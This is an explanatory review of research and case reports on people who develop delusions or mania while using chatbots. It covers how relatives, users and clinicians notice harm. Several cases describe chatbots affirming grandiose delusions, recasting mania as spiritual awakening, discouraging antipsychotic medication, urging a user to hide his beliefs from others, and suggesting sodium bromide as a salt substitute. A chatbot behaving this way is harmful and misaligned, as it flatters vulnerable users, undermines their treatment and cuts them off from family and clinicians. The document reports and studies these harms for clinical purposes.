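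For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through such an episode. Looking back, some described lost sleep, lost money and strained relationships, which are the things that worry relatives. The researchers' conference poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, lists as another theme that users had rejected the concerns of people around them, including family members. So in at least some cases, relatives noticed the problem and said so at the time, but the user acknowledged it only afterwards.

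The interviews suggest that users and relatives may agree more after an episode than during it. But Yang and colleagues recruited from an online community of people with similar experiences, and members of such groups learn from one another. In the Human Line Project's group, newcomers write an introduction and read everyone else's, and some join calls where families describe what they went through. A user who later says that he neglected his wife may be remembering it, or may have come to see it that way after hearing other families' accounts.

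Yang and colleagues interviewed no relatives. Østergaard proposes case reports by clinicians, interviews with patients and experiments with volunteers. His proposals also leave out relatives, although many have written to him.

The closest work with families concerns conspiracy theories. In *You lose the person; they're still there but you don't recognize them*, Kamitz, Green and colleagues (2026) studied how such beliefs affect the believer's romantic partner. Dex could easily have said the words in the title. If partners of conspiracy believers describe the same estrangement with no chatbot involved, some of what relatives report to the Human Line Project may be common to living with anyone consumed by a belief.

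### Why the gap is hard to interpret

The two sets of accounts described different kinds of people. The median age was 30 among users who wrote about themselves and 38 among the people relatives wrote about. Twelve of the first-hand accounts concerned someone under 18, compared with one of the second-hand accounts. Thirteen users but only two relatives named Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. Relatives wrote 21 accounts about married people, compared with ten from users, and only relatives reported divorces and lost custody of children. A report about a lonely 16-year-old attached to a fictional character would differ from one about a married 40-year-old man who thinks he has made a chatbot conscious, even if the same person wrote both.

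Relatives may also write only when things are very bad. They described grandiose beliefs more than twice as often as users did (45.6% against 20.0%), and mania too (12.2% against 5.3%), which is consistent with this. But if their cases were simply much more serious, more of them should have ended in hospital. Users and relatives reported almost the same rate of admission to hospital, as the table shows, and of involuntary admission (8.4% and 8.9%). Loss of a home was no more common in the relatives' accounts either. These figures are not decisive, because a person who sees nothing wrong is less likely to go to a doctor, so severe cases can go untreated. Still, severity is unlikely to explain the whole 54-point gap in reports of isolation.

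The gap could also be too small because the writers chose to come forward. Brooks told Harrison Dupré that for every email he gets from someone like Nicholls, he gets another from a user who insists that Brooks was never delusional and had found something real. Such users have no reason to fill in a form about harm. Their relatives would disagree with them most, so their absence makes users as a group look more perceptive than they are.

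Some of the differences could come from the forms. The relatives' form asked directly about isolation and belief in AI consciousness, two items with large gaps. People answer yes to a direct question more often than they volunteer the same fact, so unless users had equally direct questions, relatives were more likely to report both. The researchers also recorded whether a chatbot had claimed to be conscious, but only for users. Of the 95 users, 28 (29.5%) said that it had, while raters judged that 16.8% believed AI was conscious. The subject was therefore more common in users' accounts than the row in the table suggests.

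A previous psychiatric diagnosis appears in 54.7% of the users' accounts and 8.9% of the relatives', but this difference is not surprising because the relatives' form did not ask about diagnoses. Pooling the two groups gives 32.4%, from which a reader could wrongly conclude that two-thirds of these people had been well before. The project's own publicity could lead to a similar mistake. Irish Tech News quotes a report in *The Guardian* that more than 60% of the project's members had no history of mental illness. That is hard to reconcile with the users' accounts, more than half of which mention a diagnosis, although the project's members and the people who fill in its survey are not necessarily the same.

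Leaving a problem off a form is also different from denying it. The raters marked a feature as present if the account described it, so the 66 users without a mark for isolation may have been isolated and written about something else. People writing for other purposes leave out even more. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of posts on a Reddit forum for people with AI companions, found stories of damaged relationships with family and friends in 2.1% of posts, but the families of the other posters were not necessarily content. One person who did raise the subject had told other people about the companion and found that "they were distraught".

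Nobody checked any of the 185 accounts against medical records, chat logs or a second witness. Relatives can notice a real change but mistake its cause. One mother in the support group flew to her son's house because she believed ChatGPT was feeding his paranoia, but he was also addicted to methamphetamine, which can cause paranoia by itself. If she had filled in a form with questions only about chatbots, a reader might never have learned about the drug.

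### What a paired study would need

To find out what relatives notice and users do not, researchers would have to ask both about the same person. The percentages from separate groups can't show this, even if the groups were perfectly matched. Suppose 100 pairs of users and relatives produced roughly the same totals for isolation, with 30 users and 84 relatives reporting it. All 30 of those users might have a relative who agreed, in which case relatives would have missed nothing that users reported and noticed 54 cases that users did not. But the same totals could come from 14 pairs in agreement, 70 cases that only the relative reported and 16 that only the user did, and relatives would then have missed more than half of the cases that users reported.

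Researchers should recruit participants whether or not anyone has reported harm. They could invite heavy chatbot users from the general population, or patients starting treatment at a clinic, and ask each to name someone who sees them often. They would need some pairs in which nothing seems to be wrong, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether relatives call people isolated when they are only busy or absorbed in a new hobby.

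Users and relatives should answer the same questions about the same period, such as "On how many of the past 14 days did you (or he) see a friend in person?" Relatives need to be able to answer "I don't know" separately from "no", because much of the gap in Morrin and colleagues' data could be things that relatives didn't know about and raters had to count as absent. It would also help to ask relatives how they know. Researchers who interviewed the families of people drawn into the QAnon conspiracy theory asked what had first made them notice, over what period the person changed, and whether they attributed the change to the belief. The same questions would suit chatbots, especially the last, which lets relatives mention other possible causes, such as methamphetamine use.

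Users and their partners would have to answer separately and in confidence. The Wheatley Institute, at Brigham Young University, found that 10–15% of young adults with a partner regularly interact with an AI romantic companion. More than half of those who do so hide it wholly or partly from their partner, according to the Institute for Family Studies, and 69% say it matters to them that their partner does not learn the full extent. These users will tell a researcher the truth only if they trust that the researcher will not share it. Their partners may sincerely report no chatbot use.

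When a user and a relative disagree, researchers need another source to check their reports against. Chat logs would settle some points, such as how many hours the user spent chatting and whether the chatbot claimed to be alive. Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) used logs from 19 people, some supplied by family members, in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, and a Stanford University project called SPIRALS invites people to send transcripts along with their account of a harmful experience. Logs give little information about whether someone still sees friends. A clinician could assess that, and the user's insight, by interviewing the user without knowing what either person had reported.

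Researchers would need to question users and relatives more than once. In their earlier article on testing chatbots, Morrin and colleagues note that the less obvious harms, such as broken sleep, may come before a marked deterioration. A study that begins at hospital admission would have to rely on participants' memories of the weeks before. With a short questionnaire every week or two, researchers could see whether the relative's answers changed before the user's did, and by how long. They could also see whether the two sets of answers converged again as the user recovered, as the interviews by Yang and colleagues suggest.

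Some pairs of users and relatives would never enrol in a study. A man who thinks his wife is part of a conspiracy will not nominate her as his informant, and a user who has cut off her family has nobody to nominate. Researchers could at least count the people who refuse and record why. They could also ask at the outset for permission to keep contacting the relative if the user drops out, since the relatives of users who leave partway through may have the most to report.

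## What do the clinical case reports show about who noticed what?

Clinicians' case reports come closer to a paired study than the Human Line Project's accounts do. Each follows one person, and the better ones present the patient's own account alongside a relative's, the examination findings and sometimes the chat log. In three of the eight published cases of psychosis or mania described here, a partner or relatives brought the patient to hospital. In two, the patients themselves reported that something was wrong but blamed the wrong thing. The other three reports do not specify who noticed first. The chatbot's role in the illness often emerged late, in one case about six months after the patient had gone home.

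### Relatives who brought the patient in

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) gives the fullest account. A man in his thirties with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department in England with his partner and a friend, who had watched him behave abnormally for about seven days. The behaviour had started after a recreational event where he took roughly 10 grams of dried magic mushrooms and a liquid preparation of the same drug, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He had since slept about five hours in six nights. He was euphoric, impulsively approached strangers, was hard to follow and was intensely preoccupied with ChatGPT.

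The man came willingly, but he thought his main problem was insomnia. He described the rest as a creative and spiritual awakening, and believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected and should be studied. He said he was using the chatbot for "post-psychedelic integration", which means making sense of a drug experience afterwards, and that it had affirmed his awakening. His partner described the same conversations as long, emotionally intense and likely to be feeding his beliefs. Both reported the chatbot use, but they disagreed about whether it was a good thing.

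When clinicians examined him, his speech was rapid, his ideas jumped about, and he held fixed grandiose delusions. They diagnosed a manic episode with psychotic features, brought on by drugs. They prescribed olanzapine, an antipsychotic that also treats mania, but he refused it and said a chatbot's advice had influenced him. They judged that he could not make a decision about admission and detained him under the Mental Health Act.

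He later gave Shah and Morrin a transcript that runs from the aftermath of the drug episode to his wait in the emergency department. When he asked what mania is, the chatbot took the question as a sign that he was well, replying that mania usually involves a loss of insight, whereas he was "checking in, wanting care". When he asked why he was in hospital, it told him that people who lacked the context of his "inner awakening" could mistake it for mania or psychosis. That reply gave him a reason to dismiss both his partner's worry and the doctors'. The chatbot also discouraged him from taking olanzapine and recommended supplements.

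The chatbot encouraged him in parts of the transcript, but it also told him to get enough sleep, not to leave his job without a plan, and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. He asked it whether his experiences were real and whether its answers were correct. These questions suggest some doubt, which is missing from the clinicians' description of fixed delusions. Perhaps he had doubts only at certain moments, or found them easier to type than to say to a doctor.

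As he recovered, his account became closer to his partner's. Back home after two weeks in hospital, he called the episode a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis" and said the chatbot had amplified his ideas and contributed to conflict with his family. He later wrote that he had started ignoring all advice from family, friends and doctors. By then, staff had taught him about the limits of health information from chatbots, so he may have learned part of this interpretation from them.

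A Danish student in his twenties also reached hospital because of his family. According to the psychiatrists who treated him, relatives noticed on a trip about eight weeks earlier that he was elated, unusually talkative and worried about the state of the world. He then saw a psychologist occasionally, and they thought he was slightly better. In the last week he sped up again. A few days before his admission he spent two days around the national parliament until the security service asked him to leave, and on the day he was admitted he contacted several prominent politicians. He told the emergency staff that this was why his family was worried, but he thought he was offering to help a country in trouble.

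He also told them that some of his ideas had developed while he was writing to ChatGPT, and nobody followed this up. On the fifth day he went home against advice, and the staff considered him no longer psychotic. Months later he said he had still been psychotic and had known what to say to get out. He had agreed to take olanzapine but never took it.

About six months after his discharge, the student read a newspaper article about chatbots and delusions and contacted the journalist. His psychiatrist then read the full chat log. The student had uploaded some 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. Over the following weeks, he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement that could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT kept confirming this belief, even while he was on the ward, and urged him not to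 tell people who did not understand him. The psychiatrists saw how grandiose he had been only once they had the log, and they then settled on a diagnosis of mania with psychotic symptoms.

His family were right that he had changed, but one sign they reported is less certain. They remembered him sleeping less than usual on the trip, while his smartwatch recorded around eight hours a night over the whole period. Both could be true if he had only a few short nights. A clinician who relied on lost sleep to identify mania might still have missed it.

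*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a case in which parents found the log much sooner. They brought their 13-year-old daughter to hospital after a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia, confusion that came and went, and bizarre behaviour. She was hearing the voices of ancestors and politicians. When her parents confiscated her phone, they found thousands of messages to a chatbot, the earliest from three months before. The chatbot had told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and its answers about past lives suggested she had supernatural powers. She later said she used to stay up for five hours at night talking to it, "like a replacement friend". The behaviour that alarmed her parents had begun only a week earlier, so for most of those three months they had either noticed nothing or not been worried enough to act.

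### Facts that clinicians learned late

A relative may see that someone is hiding something without knowing what it is. This happened to the parents of the guarded 19-year-old whom Palaniyappan and Krishnadas describe. He had come to their clinic because he was withdrawn and behaving oddly. He believed that online media carried coded messages about a mission, and he avoided drinking water in case it dissolved them. The clinic prescribed the antipsychotic paliperidone, and his parents helped while the dose went up. After six weeks, the clinicians had seen little improvement and his parents knew about his evenings with a chatbot, but nobody had yet connected the two.

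A peer-support worker, a role usually held by someone who has experienced mental illness, made the connection. The worker got on very well with the patient, who was talking for several hours a day to a chatbot he called Noah, "the only person that understands me". When the patient raised concerns about paliperidone, Noah agreed that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas think the skipped doses probably contributed to his poor response. If they had not found out about them, they might have concluded that his illness was resistant to treatment and prescribed a different drug when he was not reliably taking the first.

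The patient confided in a peer-support worker rather than his parents, who lived with him, or his clinicians, who had the training. He had reason to be careful with both groups because he had begun to distrust his medication, which the clinicians had prescribed and his parents were helping with. One case cannot show that peer-support workers generally hear more, but it suggests that a patient's willingness to talk may depend on what the listener could do with the answer.

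With his and his parents' agreement, the clinic switched him to a long-acting injection, so he no longer had to decide every day whether to take a tablet. The staff avoided arguing over whether Noah was right and talked about the harm its advice had done. Over about three months, he came to hold his delusions less firmly, used the chatbot less and went to more social groups in person. He also said he was disappointed that the chatbot had misled him. His improvement fits with missed doses having been the problem, though the clinic changed several things at once. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas acknowledge that lack of insight could also explain the failed treatment, and they do not say how many doses he had missed.

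In another case, the clinicians learned most from the chat log. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional who had worked with language models and understood how they work. After being on call had left her 36 hours short of sleep, she asked ChatGPT whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. She spent another sleepless night on the question. Within hours of the chatbot telling her that she was not crazy, she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with her brother. The report does not record who noticed or how she got to the hospital. The episode developed so quickly that a relative who phoned once a week could have missed all of it.

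In her log, the chatbot warned her that it could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. She also pressed it to "unlock" information about him and told it to use "magical realism energy". The chatbot then said that tools for digital resurrection were emerging and that she could build an AI that sounded like him. Someone who heard only her side might have thought the chatbot made the idea up, and someone who read only the warnings might have thought it behaved responsibly.

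The person closest to the user can also become part of the delusion. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) describes a 30-year-old software developer who started using a chatbot for emotional support about a year before she sought treatment. Over some months her use rose to several hours a day, often late at night. She talked less to her husband, quarrelled with him more and withdrew from other people. At first she did not see the chatbot as a problem, because her mood had improved and she felt understood. Its replies were so close to what she wanted to hear from her husband that she came to believe he was secretly writing them.

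Her husband was well placed to see these changes, but Treuer and Incze do not report what he noticed. He would have had ordinary explanations for most of them, since the couple had a two-year-old who was often ill, she was under pressure to return to a demanding job, and she had long been unhappy in the marriage. If he had asked about the chatbot, she might have taken the question as further evidence that he was behind it.

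### Patients who raised the alarm themselves

Some patients know that something is badly wrong but are mistaken about what it is. *Machine Madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes a 41-year-old freelancer who called the police from a hotel because he felt "spooked". He believed that unseen forces were targeting him over his work with AI. In the emergency department, his account was disorganised and wandered off the subject. His father explained that his son had been working longer and longer hours with AI, barely sleeping and shouting about it, and that he used cannabis, testosterone and growth hormone. Urine and hormone tests supported the father's account of the drug use.

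The father's report was especially useful because it covered both the AI and the drugs. Otherwise, the doctors might have paid less attention to a drug problem that had made his son psychotic before, or might not have learned that the AI was why he was hardly sleeping. The report did not lead to treatment, because the son declined admission, did not meet the legal criteria for detention, and left the next day.

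A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history likewise sought help on his own, telling emergency staff that his neighbour was poisoning him. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) reports that he at first denied taking any medicines or supplements. The first clue was a blood chloride reading of 126 millimoles per litre, above the normal maximum of 108. The usual test counts bromide as chloride, and after consulting poison specialists, the doctors concluded that he probably had bromism, a form of bromide poisoning that can cause paranoia and hallucinations. His bromide level turned out to be more than 200 times the upper limit of normal.

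He explained where the bromide came from only as he improved. He had read that table salt was harmful and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced salt with sodium bromide, bought online, for three months. He was right that something was poisoning him. He may have left the bromide out at first because he thought of it as a kind of salt and not as a supplement. If so, a question about his diet would have worked better than one about his medicines. Nobody had the chat log, so the account of ChatGPT's part relies on his memory. When Eichenberger and colleagues asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide, with no specific health warning.

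This harm differed from delusional reinforcement because he had followed bad information, and the chemical then made him psychotic. A partner might well have noticed an unfamiliar jar in the kitchen, but the report mentions no relatives.

In a Spanish case, by contrast, the user recognised the danger herself and told a chatbot before anyone around her had noticed. *"Digital self-harm" as a double-edged sword* (García Cerdán, Ligero Argudo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 15-year-old girl with several previous admissions for self-harm and suicide risk, whose social life was mostly online. She told a chatbot built for suicide prevention that she felt an urge to hurt herself, and her message led to an emergency call-out and a hospital admission.

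### Whether the chatbot caused the illness

An observer who correctly notices that someone is ill and using a chatbot heavily may still be wrong to conclude that the chatbot use caused the illness. In López González's article *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist who helped write up the case of the woman and her dead brother, describes three possible relations between chatbot use and psychosis. Heavy use could be a symptom of the illness, it could bring on psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, or it could make someone already predisposed fall ill sooner or more severely.

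To illustrate the first possibility, Sarma mentions a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic, though the showers do not cause the mania. A psychiatrist quoted in *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care*, a study of Korean psychiatrists, noticed that patients talked to ChatGPT more whenever they relapsed. Treuer and Incze also accept that the software developer's chatbot use may have reflected an illness that had already begun. If use is only a symptom, a sudden increase is still valuable for a relative to notice, but taking the chatbot away would do little for the illness.

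The Danish student is the best candidate for the second possibility. He had no psychiatric history, no family history of serious mental illness and no drug use. He uploaded 200 pages of his diary about three months before his admission, and his family first saw a change about a month after the upload, as one would expect if the chatbot was the trigger. He is sure he would not have fallen ill without ChatGPT, and his psychiatrists agree, though they acknowledge that nobody can know. But both his parents had just learned that they were seriously ill, another close relative was dying, he had a thesis to finish, and an injured foot kept him from exercising. A first manic episode can also begin in a person's twenties without a chatbot, and uploading the diary might even have been an early sign of one.

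In the other cases the rival explanations are stronger. Shah and Morrin consider drugs the more likely cause of their patient's episode, and he also had gambling debts, was stressed at work and was still grieving a parent. The 13-year-old probably had a virus, drank highly caffeinated energy drinks and had a family history of mood disorder. About two months later she became depressed and was diagnosed with bipolar disorder, which could explain the mania by itself.

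The woman who hoped to reach her brother took a prescribed stimulant, had depression and anxiety, and described herself as prone to magical thinking. Her relapse three months later is some evidence against blaming the chatbot. By then she was using GPT-5, a newer model that she found "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues report that her delusions returned largely without its encouragement. Her psychiatrist had meanwhile stopped her antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she had lost sleep because of a flight. Pierre and colleagues still conclude from the earlier logs that the chatbot helped her first delusions form.

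Most of these cases involve lost sleep, which can contribute to mania and psychosis without any technology. But the 13-year-old and the software developer both lost sleep by talking to a chatbot. A relative who reports that someone is awake all night with a chatbot may be describing a cause, a symptom or both. It would help to know which came first, and a partner is more likely than a doctor to remember.

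A chatbot's influence is easier to trace on treatment than on the illness itself. Two patients refused medication or skipped doses after a chatbot advised them against it, and one told his doctors that the advice had influenced him. But the chatbot was probably not the only reason. Shah and Morrin's patient was again not taking olanzapine weeks after his care plan had restricted ChatGPT, and he recovered without the drug. The Danish student never took his medication either, and no one has reported that a chatbot advised him against it.

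A larger set of records points mostly to the third possibility. For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee and found 28 people with a psychotic disorder whose chatbot use had apparently made their psychosis worse. They judged that chatbot use had amplified existing symptoms in 18 people, that AI had become the focus of the delusion in six, and that chatbot use had brought on symptoms in only three people who were previously healthy. They could not classify the remaining case.

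Twenty-five of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication before, and 16 had already been in a psychiatric hospital. Seventeen were in their first psychotic episode, but this doesn't show that chatbots made healthy people ill, because people in a first episode have often had other psychiatric illnesses. Relatives who say that someone was "completely fine before" may be leaving out years of treatment for depression or anxiety, or may never have known about it.

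### Which cases reach a journal

A case report exists only if someone noticed the harm and the patient reached a clinician who learned about the chatbot and thought the case worth publishing. The reports therefore cannot show how often partners, parents or doctors miss such harm. The Danish case nearly went unreported. If the student had not read that newspaper article, his hospital record would have described a young man with mania and grandiose ideas about politics, and mentioned ChatGPT only in passing.

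Bergson and colleagues' figure of 28 in 215,712 patients, or about one in 7,700, has the same weakness, because a keyword search finds only what a clinician wrote down. The true number may be much higher. The next section covers how much clinicians miss by not asking.

Dramatic cases are also more likely to be written up. All eight of these patients became psychotic or manic, and most were hospitalised. A psychiatrist has much less to report about someone who is merely dependent on a chatbot or has slowly stopped seeing friends. The reports therefore provide evidence mostly about delusions, and little about dependence or social withdrawal in people who are otherwise well.

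Reviews that pool the cases do not show who noticed the problem either. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) refers to 35 clinical cases, but most are reviews, opinion articles or studies of other kinds, and only five are reports of a single patient. Its table records each patient's age, vulnerabilities and chatbot use, but not who noticed the problem. The original reports seldom present this as a finding, and in several the reader has to infer it from a phrase such as "accompanied by his partner".

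The chatbots have changed as well. Shah and Morrin's patient used GPT-4o. So did the woman whose brother had died, during her first episode. The Danish student's conversations date from early 2025. OpenAI has since replaced those models. Of the 28 Vanderbilt patients, 24 had their chatbot use recorded after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Bergson and colleagues cite simulations in which GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations, while the later GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge a delusion. When Shah and Morrin's patient tried the same prompt on a different model, it suggested he speak to a doctor.

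A user who says strange things to a current chatbot may therefore get better answers than these patients did. The signs that relatives saw are less likely to be out of date, since sleeplessness, secrecy and messages to politicians do not depend on the chatbot's version. The woman relapsed while using GPT-5, so another episode is possible even with a less agreeable chatbot.

### Signs by observer

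The table lists what each observer noticed and what emerged later or from another source. No teacher appears in any of these cases, not even the one about a 13-year-old.

| Observer | Signs they noticed | What came out later or from another source |
|---|---|---|
| Partner and friend (Shah and Morrin) | A week of euphoria, almost no sleep and long, intense conversations with ChatGPT | The chatbot's replies playing down mania, and the patient's own questions about whether his experiences were real |
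| Family of the Danish student | Elation and talkativeness eight weeks before admission, then messages to politicians | The secret "resistance movement" and ChatGPT's advice not to tell people who did not understand |
| Ward staff treating the Danish student | Apparent recovery by the fifth day | He was still psychotic, and he never took the medication |
| Parents of a 19-year-old (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas) | Secrecy, avoidance and evenings alone with a chatbot | The chatbot had encouraged him to skip doses |
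| Clinicians treating the same patient | Little improvement after six weeks on medication | The skipped doses, which a peer-support worker's conversations with him helped to explain |
| Parents of a 13-year-old (Aquilina) | A week of insomnia, confusion and bizarre behaviour | Three months of messages on her phone, and later a diagnosis of bipolar disorder |
| Father of a 41-year-old (Caldwell and Ho) | Very little sleep, ever longer hours with AI, agitation and drug use | Test results that supported his account of the drugs |
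| Hospital doctors (Eichenberger and colleagues) | Paranoia and an abnormal chloride reading | Three months of eating sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT |

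## What should clinicians ask, and how much do they miss if they do not?

Clinicians who do not ask hear about a patient's chatbot use only if the patient or a relative mentions it. Danish hospital records and a Belgian survey suggest that most patients' chatbot use never comes up, though nobody has measured how much harm goes unnoticed as a result. Several groups have published questions for clinicians, but there is no good evidence yet on how well the answers identify patients who are being harmed.

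### What the records leave out

Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard (2026) searched the records of nearly 54,000 people whom the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region treated between September 2022 and June 2025. Staff wrote more than ten million notes in that time. As Petrova reports in *AI and mental health* (2026), the researchers looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings that they got from ChatGPT, such as "ChatJPT". The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen read the notes separately, settled disagreements by discussion, and judged that chatbot use had possibly harmed 38 of the patients.

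Worsened delusions were the most common harm, in 11 patients. Six had suicidal thoughts that the chatbot seemed to have worsened, or had asked it about ways to injure themselves. Five with eating disorders had used chatbots to count calories obsessively. A few became more manic, and others compulsively used a chatbot to quiet the intrusive thoughts of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness, and 20 who used them for practical tasks.

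Thirty-eight in 54,000 is about one in 1,400, but this is not the rate of harm. The 54,000 include everyone the service treated, whether or not they had ever used a chatbot, and the period begins two months before ChatGPT came out. The 38, like the Vanderbilt patients, include only people whose chatbot use a clinician wrote down, and staff did not routinely ask. If just 2% of the patients had talked to a chatbot about their mental health, the notes would have missed nearly nine in ten of those 1,080 people. The search terms also favoured one brand, so a note that mentioned only Gemini or "an AI friend" would not have come up.

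The figure of 38 out of 126 is also not the rate of harm among chatbot users, because harmful use is probably over-represented in the notes. A psychiatrist is more likely to write down that a chatbot reinforced a patient's delusion than that it helped him plan his week.

The figure does not prove that chatbot use caused harm either. As in the single case reports, chatbot use may have been a symptom. A patient who asked a chatbot about ways to injure herself may already have been suicidal. The researchers relied only on the clinicians' notes and had no comparison group.

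Østergaard says in Aarhus University's *New research* that the search found only "the tip of the iceberg". Notes of possible harm became more frequent over the period, and he attributes part of the increase to staff becoming more aware of chatbots. A higher count in a few years could therefore reflect more harm or just more clinicians asking about chatbots.

### How often clinicians ask

There is little evidence on how often clinicians ask patients about chatbot use. Kahlon and colleagues report that the question is not yet standard at intake, the first appointment, where a clinician takes the patient's history. More than three-quarters of the psychologists in the APA's 2026 survey had patients who discussed using AI for mental health, according to epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026). That figure does not show how often psychologists ask, because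 it counts those who heard about AI use from one patient the same as those who ask everybody. Although 97% of the psychologists told the APA that chatbots may inadvertently reinforce negative behaviours or delusional beliefs, they may still not ask patients about using them.

Patients seldom volunteer that they use chatbots for mental health support. Besides the students, Bernaerts and colleagues surveyed 276 members of the Belgian public who used chatbots this way. Of the 111 who were in treatment, 71 (64%) had not told their therapist. Of those whose treatment had ended, 88% had not told theirs, but some had probably finished treatment before they tried a chatbot, because only about one in ten of the 276 had used one this way for more than a year. All of them had answered a public appeal for chatbot users, so they may not be typical. The figures also do not distinguish people whose therapist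 never asked from people who were asked and hid it. In a US survey, most young chatbot users told no one, although they were more likely than non-users to have recently talked to a clinician about their mental health.

Patients sometimes leave out the most important thing a therapist could know. In 2025 the writer Laura Reiley described how her daughter, who died by suicide, had confided in ChatGPT but not in her therapist. Nobody can know whether a question about chatbots would have helped. A person who hides suicidal thoughts from a therapist may also hide the chatbot. But Tom Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, points out in Michigan Public's *'How are you using AI?'* that people often tell chatbots things they tell no one else for fear of being judged. Some patients might find it easier to admit that they talk to a chatbot at night than to say what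 they talk about, and the therapist could then ask more.

*AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort*, a small audit, describes 28 patients in Nigeria whom two clinicians asked about technology and AI during ordinary interviews between April and August 2025. Twelve described stress specifically about AI, and for seven of them it came from conversations with a chatbot. Three said that their suicidal thoughts had got worse after a chatbot seemed to reject them or dismiss their feelings. A clinician who expected chatbots only to flatter users might have missed these three cases. Nobody knows how many of the 28 patients would have raised any of these problems without being asked.

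### How to raise the subject

The published advice mostly favours asking without disapproval. *Patients use AI-clinicians should ask how* (Saba and Weeks, 2026) makes this case in *JAMA Psychiatry*, and Shaddy Saba, who teaches social work at New York University, suggested some wording to Michigan Public. The clinician mentions that a lot of people now use tools like ChatGPT for emotional support, then asks whether the patient has tried it and what they found helpful. Only then does the clinician ask whether anything was unhelpful or caused problems, and offer to explain risks such as the loss of privacy. This order makes sense because a patient who expects a lecture has reason to stop talking. Vaile Wright of the APA called the recommendations "very aligned" with the association's November 2025 health advisory.

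Thomas Kim, a psychiatrist in Austin, takes a sterner approach in Pierce's *Bot Talk* (2026). He recommends that physicians ask about AI as they ask about access to firearms, neglect or abuse. Those questions are all about danger, so a patient who enjoys talking to ChatGPT may infer that the physician considers it dangerous and say as little as possible. Treating AI use as neither good nor bad, as Saba does, seems a better way to begin. Kim's approach suits the later questions, about safety, where a clinician should not sound casual.

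Clinicians who ask only about emotional support will miss some people, because harm can start with practical use. Kahlon and colleagues cite a 33-year-old man with schizophrenia who had been stable on paliperidone. He began asking ChatGPT for routine home safety advice and gradually came to read its stock replies as warnings meant for him. He stopped his medication, spent more and more time checking things, and relapsed. Early on, he could truthfully have told a doctor that he did not use AI for emotional support.

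*Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* (Brenner, Gutwald and colleagues, 2026) suggests a broader opening question, which asks whether any AI tool the patient has used for information, support, journaling or decisions has been important to them, for better or worse. It also suggests telling patients that they need not answer. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health* (Nadkarni, Faust and colleagues, 2026) is a guide for primary care. According to its publisher's summary, *How to Counsel Patients About Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, the doctor first finds out what need the patient wants the chatbot to meet, and then whether the patient is using it safely and whether it adds to professional care or replaces it. This approach is more useful for patients who ask about chatbots than for those who have not mentioned them.

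The guidance also differs on whom to ask. Kahlon and colleagues want clinicians to ask everyone, and to ask again at later visits. Hudon, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI*, offer interview questions for when a patient discloses AI use or the clinician thinks it relevant. Not giving every patient the full interview is reasonable, given how little time most appointments allow. But a clinician who waits for disclosure will never question the patients who keep quiet, and in Belgium most did. Asking every patient one opening question would avoid this problem and take perhaps half a minute. The clinician could then save the remaining questions for those who say yes or give other cause for concern.

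Saba and Weeks, quoted in the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2026), believe that clinicians already have the skills for these conversations. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, has some evidence that they need more. His team sent a short case to more than 100 mental health clinicians and asked how they would respond, as he describes in *How to Talk to Patients About Their AI Use*. In the case, a man with OCD and anxiety has stopped going to a support group that was helping him and spends several hours each night talking to a chatbot, which he says understands him better than anyone.

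Most of the clinicians responded with curiosity, but many did not ask the basic questions of how much the man in the case used the chatbot and in what pattern. Torous calls this a teachable gap. He gives no percentages. The case already mentions "several hours", so some clinicians may have thought they had the answer. The case also begins after the man has told his therapist about the chatbot, which is the hardest step. Still, the responses suggest that a friendly opening is not enough, and that it would help clinicians to know beforehand what they want to find out.

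### An interview from first question to risk

The questions in the table draw on the advice of Saba and Weeks, Torous, Hudon and colleagues, and Brenner and colleagues, and on what went unasked in the published cases. Nobody has tested the questions in this order or as a set.

| Question | What the answer can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Lots of people use chatbots or AI apps now. Do you, and what for? | Any use the patient is willing to mention, including practical use | That a patient who says no does not use one |
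| When did you last use it, and for how long? What about at night? | Long sessions and lost sleep | Whether the patient could stop |
| What do you get from it that you don't get elsewhere? | Loneliness, a need for reassurance, or simple convenience | Whether it is helping |
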